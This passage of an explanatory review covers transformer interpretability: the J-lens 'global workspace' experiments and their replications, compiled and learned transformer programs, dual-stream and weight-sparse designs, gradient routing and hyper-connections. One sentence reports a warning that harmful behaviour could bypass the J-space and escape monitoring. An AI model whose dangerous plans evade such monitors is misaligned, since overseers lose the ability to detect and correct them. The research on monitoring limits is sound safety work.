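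The same vectors matter for reasoning that never appears in the output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify a spider. Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changes its answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded on 70 percent of 50 two-step factual questions in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer, and that the swaps don't work merely because the "spider" vector contains a little of the answer "8".

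Some evidence suggests a route outside the J-space. In a larger set of 90 questions, the J-space part of an intermediate concept changed the answer 61 percent of the time, and the remainder changed it 28 percent. With the J-lens coordinates held fixed, the remainder changed the answer 6 percent of the time, so most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space.

### One concept, several operations

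An interface is most useful when many parts can use the same value. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this happens in a model by making the same swap on prompts that ask for different facts. After they swapped "France" for "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent.

Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap gave the correct new answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries but none of 48 for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly active in the J-space to begin with. The model may do arithmetic on small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the number tokens.

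Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, argues that if the model stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit would have changed at most one answer. This is a little too strong, because a J-lens vector is an average over many contexts and could overlap with several separate copies and change them all. The results for countries still show that one fixed direction is enough to control several operations, which is what matters for editing the value.

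### Connections in the weights

If many components use the J-lens vectors, this should be visible in the weights. Gurnee and colleagues passed individual vectors of equal length through the next MLP layer and measured the length of the output. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as long as random vectors did. The write vectors of neurons in the preceding layer produced outputs no longer than those from random vectors.

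Many neurons contribute to this. The researchers compared each neuron's weights with a pool containing equal numbers of J-lens vectors and nearby neurons' weight vectors. The closest match was a J-lens vector for about 15 percent of neurons in the early layers and 60 to 65 percent in the middle layers. Anthropic reports that in some parts of the network, J-space patterns and ordinary ones differ about a hundredfold in their connections.

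A few attention heads seem to specialize in copying J-space content between positions. The researchers selected the top 1 percent of heads in the middle layers by how strongly and faithfully they pass on J-lens vectors, and disabled them. At the worst-affected layers, only 67 percent of the top 25 J-lens tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 percent after disabling random heads. The model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads.

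The method itself may produce part of the result for reading, because the derivatives behind the J-lens pass through the next MLP layer. J-lens vectors should therefore tend to overlap with whatever that layer reads strongly. They also overlap unusually strongly with what earlier neurons and heads write, which the same effect can't explain because the derivatives don't pass through earlier layers. As with interference weights, though, a large overlap doesn't prove that a connection does anything useful.

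### What the model can do without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested what depends on the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position in a range of layers. They spared the vectors for tokens the model was likely to output next, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning and not just its output.

In the heaviest version of this ablation, accuracy on two-step factual questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on summarization, translation, sonnet writing and open-ended trivia fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. But the ablation had almost no effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgments or finding an answer in a passage. Performance on math problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from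 the text.

A more precise experiment used passages in a language that the text never names. The researchers swapped the J-lens vector for that language with another one and gave the model several tasks. These are the results for a Spanish passage:

| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
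| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was similar for eight passages. To keep writing in Spanish, the model must still have information about the language somewhere other than the vector the researchers changed.

Some information enters the J-space only when a task requires it to be there. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it starts new lines in roughly the right places, so it must be keeping track of their length. But no numbers appear in the J-lens readings, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties doesn't move the line breaks. If someone asks how long a line is, numbers do appear, and in one case the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

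The two versions of a fact can also conflict. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" became much more active in the J-space, but a separate measure of the programming language, with the J-space part removed, hardly changed. In this and three similar tests, the instruction shifted that measure by at most about one standard deviation, while real examples shifted it by three to six.

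### Published and private formats

The J-space resembles a published data format such as CSV, the plain-text table format that most spreadsheets and databases can open. A program that knows the format can interpret a file without knowing which program made it, but the format doesn't restrict which programs can edit the file. Changing the format can also break every program that uses it. When a module keeps its data format private, other parts of the program can access the data only through the module's functions, so its programmer can rearrange the data without breaking those other parts.

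In the tax program from the first section, the programmers could have agreed that `tax_rate` always holds a fraction. A programmer who kept to this rule would not have turned 0.20 into 20, but any function could still have changed the rate to 0.25. A common format gives a value a fixed meaning, but it doesn't restrict what can read or change that value.

Far more components read and write J-lens vectors than ordinary directions, so access to the J-space is broad. This is useful for the model, but a researcher who changes the "France" vector has to consider more possible side effects.

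Writes to the J-space aren't isolated from one another either. J-lens vectors overlap with each other and with the rest of the stream, and different tasks compete for space. In one test, the model had to copy a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits and silently working out 3² − 2. The fruits and the arithmetic appeared at the same token only 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in a control. Across similar trials, the arithmetic answer reached the top five J-lens tokens 72 percent of the time, down from 95 percent when the model had no other concept to think about.

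Even the meaning is only partly fixed, because each layer has its own J-lens vectors and their role changes with depth. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that hint at something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" in the earlier middle layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing it in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in either case.

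Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, compares consistent directions for concepts to "clear APIs", the documented interfaces through which programs use one another's code. He expects models to develop such directions for any concept that many circuits produce and use. If only one circuit reads what another writes, the pair may bypass the shared direction. Like an API, a shared direction gives circuits an agreed way to exchange values. But an API usually also hides the code behind it, and the J-space experiments don't show that the circuits on either side are hidden from each other.

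Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that the rest of the model's processing consists of "clearly encapsulated modules". To use the J-space as a module boundary, someone would have to show that a group of components receives important information only through the J-space. More than 90 percent of the variance lies outside the J-space, and the same components can read that variance too.

Dehaene and Naccache compare this arrangement with the brain. Their theory predicts a workspace of specialized neurons whose long connections link processors that otherwise work largely in isolation. A transformer starts with no division between modules and a workspace, and they find it striking that training produces something similar. But they note that the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the stream, and that information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction, whereas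 the brain sustains its workspace with feedback loops.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response by Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who separate three claims. The weakest, for which they think the evidence is strong, is that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning. The second is that these representations form a unified system, for example because they share the same mechanisms. The strongest is that this system also connects specialized modules. They want more evidence even for the second claim, since the J-space could be a collection of representations that are each easy to use but have little else in common.

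### Limits and replications

The J-lens can only name concepts that are single tokens, so it shows "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues have an extension that handles longer words, but it sometimes shows the eventual answer instead of the intermediate step. The J-lens also produces an unstructured list. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the list doesn't show how the model relates them, so it is less informative than a set of named variables with values. The researchers can't make sense of some readings.

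More importantly for encapsulation, they don't know what makes information enter the J-space, and they can't predict which tasks will use it. They warn that a harmful behavior could become automatic enough to bypass the J-space, so monitoring the J-space wouldn't be enough to catch every dangerous plan.

Nanda and two colleagues tried to replicate the work in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model. He considers the core claims confirmed, but the individual results were mixed. Swaps had only a weak effect on what the model said it was thinking of. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the test couldn't show that the model was using the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The multilingual experiments succeeded, but those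 on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed replication in a much older and smaller model. This doesn't contradict the original results, because Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large commercial models and don't know whether small models have a similar format, a less reliable one or none at all.

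## Transformers designed with separated state

Nobody designed the J-space, and nothing in the architecture restricts components to it. Other researchers have built separation into the transformer from the start, by reserving parts of the residual stream for particular variables or by constraining what training can change. Their models show what encapsulation looks like in a transformer and roughly what must be given up to achieve it.

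### Compiling a program into a transformer

The cleanest example involves no training at all. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. This program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

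```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
so_far     = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1 and `frac_prevs` is 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5.

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the token, its position and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. An MLP layer reads the token dimensions and writes `is_x`. An attention head then averages `is_x` with equal weight over the current and all earlier positions and writes the result to `frac_prevs`.

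Tracr gives each variable a subspace orthogonal to all the others and reserves it through the whole network. It also leaves out normalization, so one write can't rescale the rest of the stream. The resulting model meets all three conditions that the tax program failed: the compiler can identify which components write and read `is_x`, other writes don't change its value, and the value means the same thing in every layer.

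Lindner and colleagues then narrowed the stream to see what happens when variables have to share dimensions. They trained a matrix W to compress the stream and kept all other weights fixed. If the original stream holds x, the compressed one holds Wx and components read WᵀWx, as in the toy models of superposition. Training penalized any change in the final output or in any layer's output.

The "x" program worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. In an eight-dimensional version, the most important variables largely kept separate dimensions. The dimensions for "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, since the program depends only on whether a token is "x". The position variables, only one of which is active at a time, overlapped. `is_x` also shared some space with the input dimension for "x", which carries nearly the same information.

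Compression changed a sorting program more. The compressed version sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original model represents each token's place in the sorted list with a separate dimension for every possible place, while the compressed model seems to use one dimension whose value gives the place. The compiler's description of that variable was therefore wrong after compression, even though the training had penalized this kind of change. Too little space can evidently change how a variable is encoded, as well as add noise to it.

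### Learning the program from data

A person has to write the program before Tracr can compile it, and Lindner and colleagues don't expect anyone to compile a full language model. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) kept the reserved space but found the program by training.

In their design, each attention head selects one variable from the stream as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It writes its output to new dimensions added to the end of the stream, so it can't overwrite or overlap with anything. If each variable has k possible values and the model has L layers of H heads, the stream ends up with

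(2 + LH) k

dimensions, where the 2 stands for the token and its position.

One small model had to continue sequences such as "a1b2b2a", where the answer is "1" because "1" followed "a" earlier. It has two layers with one head each, and k is 10, so its final stream has 40 dimensions. The first head learned to use position as both query and key, and it copies the previous token into a new variable. The second head uses the current token as its query and that new variable as its key, so it finds a number that came after the same letter. This is an induction head whose variables a reader can identify by name.

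After training, the whole model converts exactly into a Python program. A programmer can set breakpoints in it or, unlike with an ordinary transformer, search for every line that contains a variable such as `attn_1_outputs`.

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven small algorithmic tasks, with sequences of at most 8 or 16 tokens. The learned programs were more than 99 percent accurate on five of them, including sorting, reversing a string and checking parentheses. Accuracy was 98.4 percent on the sixth task but only 75.7 percent on the seventh, which was to list a string's distinct tokens by frequency. The method also worked on news articles. On a standard test of finding the names of people, places and organizations in them, a learned program had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer.

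The programs and ordinary transformers both became less accurate as sequences got longer and vocabularies got larger, but the programs deteriorated faster, and in the hardest setting the gap in accuracy was over 50 percent. Friedman and colleagues mostly blame the training process. Every choice of variable is all-or-nothing, and each head has to attend to exactly one position, which is hard for methods that learn by small adjustments. For many of the tasks, a person could write a perfect program in the same format, but training didn't find it. So the poor results don't show that separated variables are too weak for these tasks, though attention to a single position is known to be less expressive than ordinary attention.

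### Two streams instead of one

A less drastic design keeps ordinary continuous vectors and divides the stream by who writes to it. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split it into a token stream x_t, which starts as the embedding, and a context stream x_e, which starts at zero. Only attention writes to the first and only MLPs write to the second:

x_t′ = x_t + Attn(x_t + x_e, x_t)

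x_e′ = x_e + MLP(x_t + x_e)

Attention computes its queries and keys from the sum of the two streams but its values from the token stream alone. MLPs take only the sum as input.

The design also divides each stream into one channel per head and limits how the channels mix. With unrestricted mixing, a model with 6 heads and 516 dimensions needs a matrix of 266,256 weights for one projection. "Independent" mixing lets each head use only its own channel. "Kronecker" mixing, which Kerce and Fox recommend, lets a head add in other heads' channels, but scales each whole channel by a single weight. This takes one weight per pair of heads, or 36 in total, few enough for a person to read. The model also normalizes each channel separately, so a large write to one channel doesn't shrink the others.

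They trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters on grade-school teaching materials:

| Mixing between heads | Validation loss (nats) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | — |
| Kronecker in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent in attention and MLPs | 2.62 | 7.9% |

These figures leave out the increase in loss from splitting the stream, because all four models already have two streams. In a separate comparison, the split raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3 percent.

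The isolation is also weaker than the names suggest, because the design restricts where components write but mostly not what they read. If the token stream holds 2 in some coordinate and the context stream holds −2, an MLP receives their sum, 0, before normalization, just as it would if both held 0. The two streams can therefore interfere exactly as they would in a single stream. The recommended version also lets the MLPs mix all the channels. Even in the most restricted version, every head computes its queries and keys from all the channels, so any channel can influence where a head attends.

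Kerce and Fox tested the split by removing one stream at a time from a trained model. The loss rose by 36 percent without the token stream and by 9.5 percent without the context stream. They take this as confirmation that the streams have separate functions. The result shows that the model needs both streams, but two streams with similar content could give a similar result. Filling the token stream with random token embeddings raised the loss by 28 percent, less than setting it to zero did, so some of the harm from zeroing it probably comes from putting the network in an unfamiliar state.

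One variant offers a firmer guarantee by freezing the token stream at its starting value. The stream then works like a constant in a program, which functions can read but not change. Heads can copy only the original embeddings, so a researcher knows exactly what they move. The variant's loss was 2.66, no worse than the normal two-stream model's.

### Removing most of the connections

Another strategy keeps the residual stream unchanged but removes most of the weights that connect to it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

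In a transformer trained to keep most of its weights at zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. This gives individual entries a meaning they normally lack, because rotating the stream would fill the model's matrices with nonzero weights, which the training prevents.

To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else held at its average value. At the same overall loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense ones. Deleting just the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

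The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A researcher could inspect all 41, which would come close to a real list of dependencies.

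Other circuits are more complicated. One that tracks how deeply lists are nested has six main channels with 283 connections, and the rest of the circuit has another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without already knowing the task. Still, the explanation led to a correct prediction. The model estimates depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal. On long lists, the model did fail to close the nesting, as did dense models of similar ability.

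Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability, in training and in use. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, making the model wider improves its capability and interpretability. But Gao and colleagues have struggled to go past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping circuits readable, and they think models of this kind are unlikely ever to match frontier models. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between the two. In early tests, they changed a concept in the sparse model, such as the type of quotation mark, and mapped the change to the dense model, whose output shifted in the expected direction.

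### Small circuits that mislead

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the work in two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits. The circuits looked interpretable but often didn't work the way the full model does.

One task was to continue a sentence such as "when mia was at the park," with "she". Pruning found a circuit of about 10 nodes for this. Drori then switched to a nonsensical task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit for that too, with about 30 nodes and over 95 percent accuracy. Pruning can therefore produce a mechanism for a task the model was never trained to do.

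Some parts also function differently in the pruned circuit than in the full model. One attention head attends mainly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the circuit. The circuit works only because the remaining value signals are nearly zero everywhere except at names. Another node responds positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the circuit.

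In a third task, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's pronoun. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost never right.

Normalization helps produce these results, as it does in self-repair. It magnifies whatever pruning leaves, so a few weak signals can determine the answer. When Drori fixed the normalization factors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

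Drori criticizes the pruning method, not sparse training. Gao and colleagues replaced removed parts with averages. Drori set them to zero, and thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits. How many connections a neuron has doesn't depend on pruning, so that advantage remains. It is still uncertain which of those connections make up a circuit, and whether the 16-fold reduction would hold under a stricter test. Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar problem when they let the supposedly unused parts of a model switch back on.

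*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights rather than circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. This is the kind of modularity that Olah hoped interpretable features would provide, although one weight can still take part in many circuits.

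### Choosing where a model learns something

Gradient routing controls which parts of a network learn from which data. In normal training, every example can adjust every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the developer attach a mask to each example. If a is an activation and m is its mask, the network uses

m a + (1 − m) stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the training signal. The value is therefore always a, and the network computes exactly what it would without the mask. But where m is 0, the example can't change the weights that produced the activation.

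In one experiment, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter language model so that predictions of the token " California" could adjust only the first entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. That entry came to represent California, and adding a number to it made the model write about the state. The tokens whose output directions lay closest to it also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the restriction had applied only to " California". The entry is about as close as a trained stream comes to a variable a programmer declares in advance. But finding California in one entry doesn't show that the other entries hold nothing about it, and any component can still read that entry.

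A more direct test for leftover information used images of handwritten digits. A network compressed each image into 32 numbers, and the researchers routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the second. They then trained a separate network to rebuild all the digits from the second half alone. It could rebuild only 5 to 9 and produced nearly the same blur for every other digit. The routing was necessary for this separation, because a network trained on only one group of digits normally produces a code that also describes the other group well.

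In the paper's largest language model, which has 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 nats on a set of potentially hazardous biology texts, but by 1.94 nats on ordinary web text. The rest of the model had clearly come to depend on the neurons for other purposes, so they weren't an encapsulated module. A little training on web text repaired most of the general damage. Even after the researchers also retrained the model on two of the biology texts, its loss remained 0.18 nats above the original on biology, but only 0.03 above it on web text.

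Routing can work even when the labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of forests from a small model trained on children's stories. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, routing and deletion removed more of that knowledge than training a new model without the labeled stories did, though it also made the model worse at other stories. They call the likely cause absorption. Once the chosen neurons have learned about forests from labeled stories, they also help with unlabeled ones, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

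### Models with several residual streams

Some recent language models have several residual streams for a different reason, which is that they perform better. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with n parallel ones, or lanes. If x is a matrix with one lane per row, a layer F changes it to

x′ = A x + qᵀ F(p x)

The n numbers in p set how much of each lane the layer reads, those in q set how much of its output goes to each lane, and the n × n matrix A mixes the lanes.

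This adds storage but doesn't isolate what is stored. Suppose there are two lanes and p is (0.5, 0.5). The layer receives 2 in a given coordinate whether the first lane holds 4 there and the second holds 0, or both hold 2, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

In *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat mixing as the main benefit of hyper-connections. In their preliminary tests, hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027, and learning the mixing matrix A alone accounted for 0.022 of that. Unrestricted mixing can be unstable, and in a 27-billion-parameter model it amplified signals by a factor of up to 3,000. The researchers therefore require the entries of A to be nonnegative and each row and column to add up to one. With four lanes, this version takes 6.7 percent more training time than a standard transformer. Others have adopted or modified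 it. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four lanes, and *KromHC* (2026) proposes another way to build the mixing matrix.

Connections are in one respect harder to trace in these models than in ordinary ones, because the model recalculates p, q and A from the contents of the lanes at every token. A neuron's read and write directions in the combined storage therefore change with the input, so a researcher cannot calculate the virtual weight between two neurons before running the model.

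Training doesn't seem to divide the work among the lanes either. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) find in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* that the signal and the interpretable features concentrate in one dominant lane, so the model behaves more like one with a single stream. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four lanes, set two of them to zero and then restored one. Restoring that lane undid 58 to 84 percent of the change in the model's predictions, on average across layers, depending on the pair. They found no pair in which recovery required both lanes, so the lanes' contents are largely redundant.

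Lanes separate if training gives them different tasks. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) trained search models in which half the lanes had to support matching by exact words and the other half matching by meaning. With two lanes, the average score on 13 search benchmarks rose from 0.431 to 0.449, compared with a model in which both tasks used both lanes. Lanes with different tasks became dissimilar only in the last layers, while lanes with the same task stayed nearly alike. Even in the last layers the separation was partial, since late MLP layers read more from the word-matching lanes and wrote more to the meaning-matching lanes. The benefit remained when the researchers switched off mixing between lanes, so it must have come from how each layer read from and wrote to them.

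### The price of reserved space

Reserved space removes interference but gives up the extra capacity that superposition provides. Giving each of the 12 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet its own dimension would require a stream hundreds of times wider than those of today's large models. Each component would need to read only a few of these dimensions, so computation need not grow as fast as the width. But Gao and colleagues expect networks with such scattered connections to remain far less efficient than dense ones.

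The designs that reduce performance the least also provide the least separation. Hyper-connections improve performance but isolate almost nothing, and the version of the Dual-Stream Transformer with the smallest performance penalty doesn't limit what its MLPs can combine. No published result shows how these penalties change in a large model. Kerce and Fox warn that the penalty for their design may grow with scale, since their training text was unusually orderly.

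Private storage also doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the contents. Friedman and colleagues trained a program to find names in news articles, and it sorts words into numbered groups. One group is easy to interpret because it contains "Australia", "France" and "Spain". Another contains "German", "television" and "newspaper", and a third contains "second", "told" and "spokesman". The program stores the group number separately, and anyone can list the lines of code that use it, but that doesn't explain what the second and third groups mean.
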